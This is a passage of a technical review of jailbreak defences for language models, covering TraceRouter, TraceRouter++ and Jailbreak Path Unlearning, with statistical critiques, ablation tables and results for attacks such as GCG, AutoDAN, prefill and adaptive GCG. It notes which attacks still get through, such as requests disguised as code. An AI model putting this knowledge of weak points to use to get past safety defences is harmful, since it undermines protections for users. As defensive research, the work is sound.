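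Random neurons can also be a weak comparison because many of them are barely active on a given prompt. Setting a neuron with an activation of 2 to zero changes the next layer's input 20 times as much as doing so to a neuron with an activation of 0.1, if their outgoing weights are equal. Two edits can therefore involve the same number of neurons and still differ greatly in strength. One way to check is to measure the relative change in the residual stream,

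‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the activation before the edit and h′ the activation after it. Matching this number is better than matching only the number of neurons, but it ignores the direction of the change. Miao and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by matching activation levels.

The most direct test of tracing compares the traced neurons with neurons selected without information about other layers. Both sets should come from the same pool of candidates, have the same distribution across layers, and receive equally strong edits. If the traced neurons still do better, the information about other layers probably helped. TraceRouter's comparison with its source neurons alone does not meet these conditions.

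The random seed affects both which circuit is selected and how the model performs on the final test. Independent runs of Yu and colleagues' method found largely different circuits, so a result from one circuit may not hold for another. Test results also vary with sampling, since a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Repeating only the final test does not measure the variation in selection.

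### How much a two-point gap means

Published defences often report success rates close to 100%, where small differences are hard to interpret. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a rate p measured on n prompts:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose one defence stops 98 of 100 attacks and another stops all 100. For the first, the formula gives 96.2% ± 3.2 points, or about 93.0% to 99.4%. For the second, it gives 96.3% to 100%. Most of the two intervals overlap.

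A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion, which is a useful check because overlapping intervals do not always mean that a difference is due to chance. There were two failures in 200 attempts. If the defences were equally good, both failures would fall on the same one about half the time (99/199), producing a gap of two points. With 300 prompts per defence and six failures against none, the probability of such a one-sided split drops to about 3%.

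Bootstrap confidence intervals don't show any uncertainty when every observed attack fails. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, so in that case every new sample also contains only failed attacks. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used this method for the ORPO version of Gemma and report an ASR of 0.0% on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, with an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 0.9%.

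Many papers give no interval. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a correctly calculated interval can be too narrow, because the formula treats every prompt as an independent test, which 24 requests for bomb-making instructions are not. The formula also assumes that the judge is right, but even JADES disagreed with people on 7.7% of the answers in Mu's main test.

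## Suppressing harmful paths while the model runs

TraceRouter is a defence that follows harmful content from layer to layer and suppresses the neurons that carry it. Shi and colleagues presented it at ICML in 2026. It changes activations on every run without changing the weights. They built it for both language models and image generators, but they tested only image generators in several of the experiments they use to justify tracing.

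### From the onset layer to the path

The method starts with pairs of prompts, one sensitive and one harmless but otherwise similar. For each layer l, Shi and colleagues calculate three numbers:

SA(l) = average attention from sensitive words to the nouns they modify

CD(l) = average difference in attention at unrelated words between the two prompts

SS(l) = average of SA(l) − CD(l) over all pairs

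The onset layer is the first local peak of SS. If the scores in the first five layers were 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.09, the onset layer would be layer 3, even though layer 5 scores higher.

SA is defined as attention from a modifier to its noun. In Llama and Mistral models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and English modifiers usually come before their nouns, so this attention would usually be zero. Shi and colleagues probably measured attention in the other direction. It is also less clear which words should count as modifier and noun in a request for instructions than in a description of a picture.

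At the onset layer, they train a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the most active features for each input. They then score each feature m:

WFS(m) = f(m) · μ(m)

ΔWFS(m) = WFS(m) on sensitive prompts − WFS(m) on harmless prompts

Here f is the fraction of prompts on which the feature is active, and μ is its mean activation. A feature that is active on 60% of sensitive prompts with a mean of 5, and on 10% of harmless prompts with a mean of 2, has a ΔWFS of 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8. If μ is averaged only over prompts where the feature is active, then f · μ is the feature's average over all prompts, and ΔWFS is a difference in means, like the refusal direction, but calculated one feature at a time.

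The autoencoder's decoder maps the top features back to the layer's ordinary activations. The coordinates with the largest absolute values become the source neurons, so "neuron" here means one coordinate of a layer's activation vector.

To trace the path, Shi and colleagues set the source neurons to zero and compare each later neuron's activation before the edit (a) with its activation afterwards (â). They rank the later neurons by a feature influence score:

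FIS(m) = P(a > 0) · E[a | a > 0] · E|a − â|

The three factors are how often the neuron is positive, its mean activation when positive, and its average shift. The product of the first two is E[max(0, a)], the average of the neuron's positive part. The score favours neurons that are strongly active regardless of the sources. For example, a neuron with an average of 10 that shifts by 0.2 scores 2, while one with an average of 2 that shifts by 0.5 scores 1, even though the second depends more on the sources. A neuron that is always negative scores zero, however far it shifts.

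The neurons with the highest scores make up the path. A mask splits each later layer's activations Z into these neurons and the rest, and the edit rescales only the path:

Z′ = (1 − λ) Z_path + Z_rest

### Results on language models

Shi and colleagues tested two open chat models, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, against five attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, a template that wraps the request in a fixed text, a prefill that writes the first words of the model's answer, and the template and prefill combined.

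They compared TraceRouter with several training-based defences, including circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. The closest rival was *HumorReject* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to deflect harmful requests with jokes instead of refusals. The table shows defence success rates (DSR).

| Defence | LLaMA3-8B, average | LLaMA3-8B, template and prefill | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, template and prefill |
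|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 2% | 6.6% | 4% |
| Circuit breakers | 97.4% | 98% | 90.6% | 90% |
| HumorReject | 98.8% | 98% | 96.6% | 97% |
| TraceRouter | 99.6% | 99% | 98.8% | 98% |

The improvement over the unedited models is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over HumorReject is less certain. The results for the unedited models and the rival defences match those of Wu and colleagues exactly, so Shi and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of repeating the attacks. Wu and colleagues used 100 harmful requests per attack and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the answers. Any difference between the two papers in attack settings or judging would affect the comparison.

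If TraceRouter was tested on the same number of requests, it failed 2 times in 500 on LLaMA3-8B, against 6 for HumorReject. Two equally good defences would differ by at least this much about 29% of the time. On Mistral-7B, TraceRouter failed 6 times and HumorReject 17, and equally good defences would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time. These calculations treat all 500 attempts as independent, although the same requests probably recur in every attack.

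The five attacks are also closely related. Wu and colleagues class them all as prefix injection, which gets the model to open its answer with a phrase of agreement. They separately tested three attacks that rewrite the request or disguise it, for instance as code. Against these, HumorReject's average on LLaMA3-8B fell to 84.0%, below the 89.0% for circuit breakers. Shi and colleagues did not test TraceRouter on attacks of this kind. HARC was also weak against requests disguised as code.

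TraceRouter slightly reduced accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, from 71.3% to 70.5% on LLaMA3-8B and from 63.0% to 62.5% on Mistral-7B. Shi and colleagues say the defence works without over-refusal, but they base this on example answers and report no over-refusal rate. In their limitations section, they discuss only whether the method would work for tasks other than safety, such as reasoning or creative writing. They did not test an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

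### Cutting a path or reversing it

Shi and colleagues recommend λ = 2, which multiplies each path neuron's activation by 1 − λ = −1. This reverses the activation's sign without changing its size, so 3 becomes −3. In a summary for ICML, they compare the method to finding the dangerous wires in a machine and cutting only those, but that describes λ = 1, which sets the path neurons to zero.

They varied λ only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. DSR here is the share of prompts that produce no nudity, and the CLIP score measures how well the picture fits its prompt.

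| λ | Effect on the path | Defence success | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 82.2% | 31.34 |
| 1 | Set to zero | 92.8% | 31.29 |
| 2 | Reversed | 99.2% | 31.27 |
| 3 | Reversed and doubled | 99.7% | 29.32 |
| 5 | Reversed and quadrupled | 99.8% | 28.52 |

With the path zeroed, 7.2% of prompts still produced nudity, and reversing it reduced this to 0.8%. Either the traced neurons missed some routes for the harmful content, or the reversed signal does more than block those neurons, such as pushing later layers towards clothed figures. A reversed signal works much like steering. For the language models, Shi and colleagues say they tuned λ to balance safety and utility but do not give its value, so the 99.6% on LLaMA3-8B may come from cutting paths or from reversing them.

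They also offer a mathematical argument that the edit should reduce harm and preserve utility. For a small edit,

change in harm ≈ −λ g · Z_path

change in utility loss ≈ −λ u · Z_path

where g and u are the gradients of a harm score and of the loss on ordinary tasks. The edit works as intended if g · Z_path is large and positive while u · Z_path is close to zero. Shi and colleagues infer both conditions from how they chose the neurons, without measuring either. But the FIS measures how far a neuron moves, not how much it affects the output.

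The mask also does not guarantee that the edit preserves utility. Z_path and Z_rest are orthogonal only because they contain different coordinates. One coordinate can still encode several concepts, which is the problem the sparse autoencoder was meant to solve. TraceRouter uses the autoencoder only to find the source neurons, and does both the tracing and the edit in ordinary coordinates.

### Controls in the first paper

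The main evidence for tracing is a comparison with suppressing only the source neurons. This comparison is the paper's only control that includes language models, but it does not keep the number of edited neurons equal.

The other controls used only image generators. On Stable Diffusion, the choice of neurons clearly matters, since suppressing the traced neurons raised DSR from 82.2% to 99.2%, while suppressing random neurons with matching activations lowered it to 68.7%.

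Shi and colleagues also amplified the traced neurons to check that they promote harmful content. DSR fell from 82.2% to 72.2% on Stable Diffusion and by 6 to 9 points on two other image generators. They take this as proof that the path acts as a switch for harmful content. But the random edit had lowered DSR on Stable Diffusion by 13.5 points, so the 10-point drop may only mean that amplification disturbed the model. The right comparison would have been to amplify random neurons.

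The method depends heavily on choosing the right onset layer, even though it rejects the idea that harm is local. Choosing the layer with the highest score, instead of the first local peak, gave a DSR of 63.7%, and choosing the first layer above a fixed threshold gave 63.6%. The unedited model scored 82.2%, so tracing from the wrong layer made the model less safe than leaving it unedited.

### TraceRouter++: moving activations towards safe values

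In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published TraceRouter++, which finds the path in the same way. It then moves the path neurons' activations towards values that the model produces on harmless prompts, instead of rescaling the neurons.

The edit comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For a single neuron, the solution is to match ranks. If an activation is higher than 80% of the values seen on harmful prompts, the method replaces it with the value that is higher than 80% of those seen on harmless prompts:

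T(v) = F_safe⁻¹(F_unsafe(v))

F(v) is the share of values at or below v, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a value. The full edit is

h′ = h + M ⊙ (T(h) − h)

where M is 1 for path neurons and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

Suppose a neuron takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on harmful prompts and 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 on harmless ones. The means are 6 and 2, so steering by the difference in means subtracts 4 from the neuron's value.

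| Original value | Set to zero | Reversed | Steered | Transported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | −8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 6 | 3 |

Only transport keeps every value within the range seen on harmless prompts. Steering corrects the average but leaves the values as spread out as before.

Steering and transport are closely related. If both sets of values follow normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the transport formula becomes

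T(v) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(v − m₁)

If the standard deviations are equal, this simplifies to v + (m₂ − m₁), which is steering by the difference in means. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that the same holds for whole activation vectors when the two distributions have equal covariances. Transport's advantage over steering therefore depends on how much the distributions differ in shape.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) had already transported activations one neuron at a time in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, using a straight line in place of the exact map. TraceRouter++ does not cite them. In their tests, the line did little better than simply shifting the mean. On Llama3-8B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 5.80% to 1.35% with the line and to 1.38% with the shift. On Gemma2-2B, the shift did slightly better.

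Rodríguez and colleagues also fitted the maps one layer at a time, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting each new one. This worked better than fitting all the maps at once, because an early edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The published algorithm for TraceRouter++ edits several layers but does not include this rerunning step.

### Neurons that depend on each other

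Treating neurons separately can miss differences in their combinations. Suppose two neurons have the values (0, 0) or (1, 1) equally often on harmless prompts, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) equally often on harmful ones. Each neuron is then 0 half the time on both kinds of prompt, so TraceRouter++ would change nothing, even though the harmful combinations never occur on harmless prompts.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge and measure this limit. After the edit, the activation distributions of individual neurons differed from the harmless ones by 0.1%, but the joint distribution differed by about 33%. Their proof that the edit moves activations as little as possible assumes that the joint distributions match exactly, so it does not apply to the method as they ran it.

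The edit also applies to every input, because TraceRouter++ has no detector for harmful requests. In the example above, it would reduce a harmless request's activation from 2 to 1. Even so, accuracy on the multilingual MMLU test fell by only 0.4 points on LLaMA3-8B and 0.6 on Mistral-7B. Answering a request took 29% longer.

### Results, over-refusal and strength

The second paper repeats the main tests with five random seeds, which helps separate real differences from luck. TraceRouter's average DSR was 99.2% on LLaMA3-8B and 97.8% on Mistral-7B, slightly below its original scores of 99.6% and 98.8%. Its lead over HumorReject on LLaMA3-8B shrank to 0.4 points. TraceRouter++ averaged 99.5% on LLaMA3-8B and 98.8% on Mistral-7B.

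Shi and colleagues now also report over-refusal, using the safe questions in XSTest. With TraceRouter++, it rose slightly, from 3.2% to 3.5% on LLaMA3-8B and from 1.2% to 2.3% on Mistral-7B. They also list 4.4% for circuit breakers and 5.2% for HumorReject on LLaMA3-8B, so both look worse than TraceRouter++ on this measure.

That comparison isn't sound. The rates for circuit breakers and HumorReject again match the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that the unedited LLaMA3-8B failed to comply with 4.8% of the safe questions, not 3.2%. Against that baseline, circuit breakers reduced over-refusal by 0.4 percentage points and HumorReject raised it by 0.4. None of the three methods appears to have a clear advantage.

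The new edit works best when it doesn't overshoot. Shi and colleagues varied its strength, λ, on LLaMA3-8B. A λ of 1 means full transport, and higher values push activations further in the same direction.

| λ | Defence success | Accuracy, multilingual MMLU | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 71.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.5% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 71.1% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 70.3% | 7.6% |
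| 3 | 99.9% | 68.5% | 12.4% |

The defence does not need to reverse the signal. Raising λ from 1 to 3 stops a further 0.4% of attacks but more than triples the refusals of safe questions.

The size of the sparse autoencoder also matters more than the first paper suggested. In that paper, DSR on Stable Diffusion stayed between 98.8% and 99.2% as the number of features rose from 16 to 128 times the number of inputs. With TraceRouter++, DSR on the same model was 99.3% with 4 times as many features as inputs but 88.1% with 8 times as many. On LLaMA3-8B, it fell from 99.5% to 93.8%. Shi and colleagues chose the best setting from these results, so the headline figures may be somewhat optimistic for a new model.

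### Different edits on the same path

Shi and colleagues applied three edits to the same traced neurons to find out how much transport contributes. Hard suppression deactivates the neurons, and linear steering shifts their activations by a constant vector. LLaVA-1.5-7B takes both images and text as input.

| Edit | LLaMA3-8B, defence success | LLaMA3-8B, accuracy | LLaVA, defence success | Stable Diffusion, defence success |
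|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 71.5% | 49.0% | 82.2% |
| Hard suppression | 74.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 96.3% |
| Linear steering | 97.4% | 70.5% | 95.7% | 72.2% |
| Transport | 99.5% | 71.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On LLaMA3-8B, steering alone gained 34.2 points, compared with 36.3 for transport. Transport did better on safety and accuracy, but most of the benefit came from shifting these neurons by either method. On Stable Diffusion, by contrast, steering made the model less safe, so transport was needed.

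Hard suppression, which deactivates the traced path, still left about a quarter of attacks on LLaMA3-8B successful. This is a problem for the first paper, because deactivating the path should stop harmful content if the content travels along it.

### How much the tracing adds

The second paper again compares the full method with a neuron-level baseline. Shi and colleagues report that the baseline did reasonably well on standard tests but much worse under prefill attacks on language models and under the P4D attack on Stable Diffusion. This comparison is weaker than the original one because the baseline suppresses isolated neurons while TraceRouter++ transports whole paths, so the two differ in the type of edit as well as in the choice and number of neurons.

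Shi and colleagues' test of the FIS is much more informative. They removed parts of the score, selected neurons with the remaining parts, and applied the same transport edit. Only the shift measures how a neuron responds to the source neurons. Selecting by frequency and mean activation is a neuron-level method because it uses no information about other layers. The last row is a separate control with random neurons.

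| Neurons selected by | LLaMA3-8B | LLaVA | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, mean and shift (the full FIS) | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Frequency and mean | 98.4% | 87.0% | 97.6% |
| Frequency and shift | 95.6% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Mean and shift | 93.2% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Frequency | 98.6% | 63.4% | 97.7% |
| Mean | 98.4% | 86.2% | 97.5% |
| Shift | 97.2% | 66.8% | 97.6% |
| Random choice | 62.8% | 51.0% | 84.7% |

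On LLaMA3-8B, selecting neurons without the shift made the defence only 1.1 points worse. Almost all of the improvement over random neurons came from choosing neurons that are often or strongly active. Adding the shift to activation frequency alone, or to mean activation alone, made the defence worse. These results are hard to explain if the shift identifies the neurons on harmful paths.

The strongest evidence for tracing comes from LLaVA. Adding the shift raised DSR from 87.0% to 99.4%, cutting successful attacks from 13.0% to 0.6%, and the shift helped in every combination. Tracing may matter more when harmful content has to pass from an image into text, but results from one such model cannot establish this.

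The table has no row without the search for the onset layer, although on LLaMA3-8B the choice of layer had a larger effect than the shift. Picking the layer with the highest score reduced DSR from 99.5% to 84.8%, and picking it by threshold reduced it to 80.8%. On Stable Diffusion, the same two rules gave 98.3% and 96.5%, far better than the 64% in the first paper. Transport seems to be less sensitive to a badly chosen layer there than reversal was.

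Shi and colleagues report that tracing a path takes 0.09 seconds, about as long as the unedited model takes to generate three tokens. Tracing requires running the model twice on every prompt, so either they used few prompts or they left out the time for those runs.

### What the traced neurons do

Surprisingly, amplifying the path made both LLaMA3-8B and LLaVA safer, and suppressing it made them less safe. The first paper had not tried this in a language model.

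| Model | Unedited | Path amplified | Path suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 63.2% | 75.8% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA | 49.0% | 78.6% | 18.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.2% | 73.5% | 98.8% |

The traced neurons in the two text-generating models seem to help those models refuse. This makes sense because the method starts with features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and a model that has learned to refuse needs such features to recognise a harmful request. Stable Diffusion doesn't refuse requests, so suppressing its harmful features just removes the harmful content.

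Shi and colleagues now describe the paths in language models as "safety-relevant" and say the paths contribute to refusal. In the first paper, the path carried harmful content and the defence worked by severing it. The new account also doesn't explain why suppressing traced neurons in LLaMA3-8B gave three different results: 61.4% in this test, 74.2% for hard suppression and 99.2% for TraceRouter. The edits may have differed in strength, and TraceRouter may have reversed the activations instead of reducing them. Without an explanation, it is difficult to say why TraceRouter works on language models.

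TraceRouter++'s success is puzzling for a similar reason. Its safe values come from harmless prompts, so the edit makes harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model. In Zhao, Li and Sun's experiments, a similar shift at every layer disabled refusal. TraceRouter++ edits only selected neurons, and some may be less active under a jailbreak than on harmless prompts. Transport would make those neurons more active.

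Alternatively, the edited model may lose track of the harmful part of the request and give a harmless answer. The study's judges counted both harmless answers and refusals as successful defences. The published examples are clear refusals, but a count of refusals would help decide between these explanations.

### An attack on the edited model

The most important addition in TraceRouter++ is a test in which GCG optimises its prompts against the edited model. Shi and colleagues ran the same optimisation on the unedited models for comparison.

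| Model | Standard GCG, TraceRouter++ | Adaptive GCG, unedited | Adaptive GCG, TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

The defence still reduced successful attacks by about a third on LLaMA3-8B and by half on Mistral-7B. But more than a quarter of attacks succeeded on LLaMA3-8B and almost half on Mistral-7B, compared with 1% or less in the standard test. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method does not offer universal robustness against attackers who know about it.

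Adaptation explains only part of the drop. The unedited LLaMA3-8B stopped 88% of attacks in the standard GCG test but only 58.4% in the adaptive one, so either this version of GCG was stronger even without adaptation or its requests were harder to defend against. The near-perfect scores in the main results therefore came partly from an easier test. GCG also only searches for text to add to a prompt. An attacker who could choose among several methods might do better.

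The paper tested no other defence against this attack, so its results cannot show whether editing a path is more robust than editing one layer. In a small test, SafeInt's single-layer edit withstood GCG attacks optimised against it. The two results can't be compared directly because the models, requests and search effort differed, but SafeInt's result does not support the claim that path-level edits resist adaptive attacks better.

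## Retraining the paths that jailbreaks use

TraceRouter edits activations every time the model runs, whereas Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU; Wang et al., ACL 2026) changes the weights. JPU trains a model to refuse jailbreak prompts, updating only the connections that seem to matter for harmful answers. Its design came from a study of why an earlier type of defence fails.

### Jailbreaks after unlearning

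That earlier defence is unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge so that getting past a model's refusals no longer produces a harmful answer. The usual technique is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make a given answer less likely. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2 in *Eraser*. They collected harmful answers from an uncensored model and trained Llama 2 to make those answers less likely, adding random text around each request to imitate a jailbreak. Two further losses kept the model's refusals and its knowledge of ordinary things, such as common chemicals, close to the original.

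Eraser, an unlearning method, reduced the success rate of persuasive jailbreaks from 67.3% to 8.8% with almost no change in general ability. But unlearning can also make a model appear safer for the wrong reason. When Lu and colleagues unlearned random strings of tokens without the two protective losses, the success rate of AIM, a fixed jailbreak prompt, fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, and general accuracy fell by 1.9 points. With the protective losses restored, AIM succeeded 19.0% of the time, so the earlier drop probably came from damage to the model.

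Wang and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model after Eraser. They compared the parameters that mattered most for plain harmful requests with those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks, using a standard importance score called SNIP:

SNIP(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

where w is a weight and L is the loss. In the middle layers, the two sets had little in common. The researchers then traced influential neurons from layer to layer and found that jailbreaks and plain harmful requests relied on increasingly similar neurons towards the output. They conclude that jailbreaks first pass through parameters that unlearning left intact and then join the usual route to a harmful answer.

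They measured the overlap between a jailbreak's neurons J and a plain request's neurons H as

IoU = |J ∩ H| / |J ∪ H|

Two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a layer would have an IoU of about 0.03.

The evidence for this diagnosis is suggestive at best, because it comes from one model and one unlearning method, with no comparison to the model before unlearning. Jailbreak prompts are longer and worded differently from plain requests, so they might rely on different middle-layer neurons in any model. Convergence near the output is also unsurprising, because neurons that make a particular opening word more likely should matter for any prompt whose answer begins with that word.

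Calling some parameters "non-erased" is also problematic. Wang and colleagues treat the parameters that matter for plain harmful requests as the erased ones, yet they class Eraser among the methods that update all of a model's parameters. Low overlap shows that jailbreaks rely on different parameters, but Eraser may have changed those too.

### From neuron paths to a flow score

To trace neurons across layers, the diagnosis used inter-layer gradient integration, a method that began in image recognition. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for one neuron per layer such that the whole set had as much influence as possible on the model's answer. They scored a set with activations a₁ to a_N as

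score = (a₁ + … + a_N) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a₁ + … + ∂F/∂a_N) dα

Here F is the probability of the correct answer. The integral averages the gradients as all the selected activations rise together from zero (α = 0) to their normal values (α = 1).

Raising the activations together avoids counting the same effect twice. Suppose an output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. Removing either neuron lowers the output from 6 to 0, so scoring them separately gives each a score of 6. If both activations rise together from 0, their average gradients are 1.5 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its average gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 6, which matches the output.

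The published formula instead multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, which gives 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. An active neuron can therefore raise a path's score even if it has no effect. For example, if a path contains one neuron with activation 1 and a constant gradient of 1, adding a neuron with activation 10 and gradient 0 raises the score from 1 to 11, while adding a second useful neuron just like the first raises it only to 4.

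The search starts at the first layer, tries every neuron there, keeps the one with the highest score and moves on to the next layer. Despite the flaw in the formula, the search found neurons that affected accuracy. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy of one image model by 26.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for the most active neuron in each layer. In three other models, the drop was between 2.4 and 5.3 points, while setting the most active neurons to zero changed almost nothing.

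Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the same score to choose neurons for unlearning in models that take images and text. In one test, they zeroed all but the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. With the path score, answer quality began to recover once k passed 32 and peaked at about 512. With a score that rated neurons individually, the model needed about 8,192 neurons per layer to come close to that peak. Both versions kept equal numbers of neurons in each layer, so this is fair evidence that scoring neurons jointly can help. The test does not show whether each neuron affects the next one on the path, because the score selects neurons for their influence on the final answer.

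JPU selects connections repeatedly during training, which would make the full calculation too slow. Wang and colleagues therefore look only at the score of the word "Sure" and use a single gradient instead of an average over many steps:

Flow = |W| · |A ⊙ ∇A|

A neuron's flow is the product of its weight W, its activation A and ∇A, the gradient of the "Sure" score with respect to that activation. A neuron with a weight of 0.5, an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.3 has a flow of 0.6. If its flow on ordinary tasks is 0.1, subtracting that leaves 0.5. Another neuron with a flow of 1.0 on jailbreaks and 0.9 on ordinary tasks ends up with 0.1, although it matters more to jailbreaks.

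The simplification removes the joint scoring, so JPU rates each neuron singly. Its score is in fact closely related to SNIP. Suppose a neuron with activation a writes to the residual stream through weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and gᵢ is the gradient at the i-th output. For a single token, the SNIP score of each weight is |wᵢgᵢa|. The neuron's own gradient is the sum of the wᵢgᵢ, which means that

a · ∇a = Σ wᵢgᵢa

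These are the same products that SNIP uses, added up before taking the absolute value. JPU differs from SNIP mainly in the target word, the extra factor |W| and the subtraction of ordinary flow.

Because the selection uses absolute values, a neuron that lowers the score of "Sure" counts as much as one that raises it, so the selected connections may include some that help the model refuse. Training can strengthen or weaken either kind, but if both are selected, the selection is not purely a path for jailbreaks.

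### How the training works

Each round starts with a sample from a store of about 200 jailbreak prompts. Wang and colleagues measure how readily the current model would give a standard refusal to each one. They discard the prompts it already handles well and vary the rest, so the training examples keep targeting the model's remaining weaknesses. The prompts all come from sampling and varying known jailbreak methods, although Wang and colleagues describe the process as a contest between an attacker who looks for the worst prompts and a defender who trains against them.

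They then calculate flow on these prompts and build a mask M, which is 1 for the top p% of connections and 0 for the others. The default is p = 0.05, which, read literally, means one connection in 2,000. In their tests, much smaller masks weakened the defence and much larger ones reduced general ability.

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_refuse + 4 L_align + L_utility

The refusal loss teaches the model to answer jailbreaks with a standard refusal. The alignment loss pulls its activations on jailbreaks towards the average activation on a set of safe examples. The utility loss preserves its answers on ordinary tasks. One step of training with learning rate η is

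θ ← θ − η [M ⊙ ∇(L_refuse + 4 L_align) + ∇L_utility]

where θ stands for all the weights. The mask covers only the two safety losses, and the utility loss can change any weight in the model. Wang and colleagues also recalculate the mask in every round, so the safety losses can change many more connections over the whole of training than one mask contains.

Unlike Eraser's loss, this one has no term that directly lowers the probability of harmful answers. Despite the "unlearning" in its name, JPU mostly teaches refusal, and the harmful knowledge may well remain.

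### Results on two Llama models

Wang and colleagues built a test set of about 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods. They compared JPU with Eraser, circuit breakers, RSFT, Safe Unlearning and Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU). RSFT fine-tunes a model to refuse known jailbreaks. Safe Unlearning lowers the probability of harmful answers while steering the model towards safe ones. CKU, from *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), freezes the feed-forward neurons that matter most for ordinary answers and applies gradient ascent to the others.

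| Defence | Attack success, Llama-2-7B | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Over-refusal, Llama-2-7B | Over-refusal, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15% | 16.43% | 28.80% | 3.20% |
| RSFT | 15.20% | 15.10% | 36.42% | 6.00% |
| Eraser | 14.76% | 15.90% | 33.33% | 5.22% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% | 27.78% | 5.44% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15% | 14.80% | 29.78% | 5.56% |
| CKU | 8.15% | 14.10% | 25.56% | 5.11% |
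| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% | 22.40% | 1.60% |

JPU stopped the most attacks on both models, cutting successful attacks by 79% on Llama 2 but by only 26% on Llama 3. The component tests below all used Llama 2, so they cannot show why JPU was so much less effective on Llama 3.

Across seven smaller attack tests on each model, JPU had the lowest or joint lowest attack success rate in 13 of the 14 results. The exception was AutoDAN on Llama 3 with reworded versions of AdvBench topics, where attacks succeeded 11.15% of the time against JPU, 10.79% against Safe Unlearning and 9.83% against CKU.

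In these 14 results, the rival defences' figures are identical to those in the CKU paper, so Wang and colleagues appear to have copied them. They left out that paper's hardest test, in which the attacker varies the sampling settings and removes the system prompt. In that test, CKU failed on 71% of requests on Llama 2 and 69% on Llama 3.

Both papers use keyword matching, which probably favours JPU. JPU trains the model to give standard refusals, whereas a model trained with gradient ascent can produce harmless text without a refusal phrase.

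Over-refusal, measured on XSTest, fell on both models. On Llama 3, however, it fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, or from 8 to 4 refusals in 250 questions, which could be chance. The comparison with other defences is also doubtful. A rate based on 250 questions must be a multiple of 0.4%. This is true of the rates for JPU and the unedited models, but not of nine of the ten rates for the other defences, so those nine probably come from a different number of questions or runs.

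General ability hardly changed. The MT-Bench score for written answers fell from 6.31 to 6.24 on Llama 2 and from 8.10 to 7.98 on Llama 3. Circuit breakers scored slightly higher, at 6.25 and 8.06.

### Path selection or fresh examples

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of JPU at a time and repeated the mixed test on Llama 2.

| Version | Attack success | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
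| Random mask of the same size | 20.0% | 56.4% |
| Fixed attack examples | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Mask chosen by SNIP | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| No utility loss | 5.1% | 56.0% |
| No alignment loss | 4.9% | 57.0% |
| Full method | 4.4% | 57.6% |

The choice of connections matters, since a random mask left the model almost as vulnerable as before. But ordinary SNIP importance accounts for most of the benefit. Switching from a random mask to SNIP lowered attack success by 12.3 points, and switching from SNIP to the flow score lowered it by another 3.3. Refreshing the attack examples lowered it by 3.5 points, about as much as switching to the flow score.

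The two improvements may depend on each other. Attack success was 7.7% with refreshed examples but SNIP selection, and 7.9% with the flow score but fixed examples. Both are close to the 8.15% for CKU, so neither change seems to achieve much alone. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with neither change, which would help to test this.

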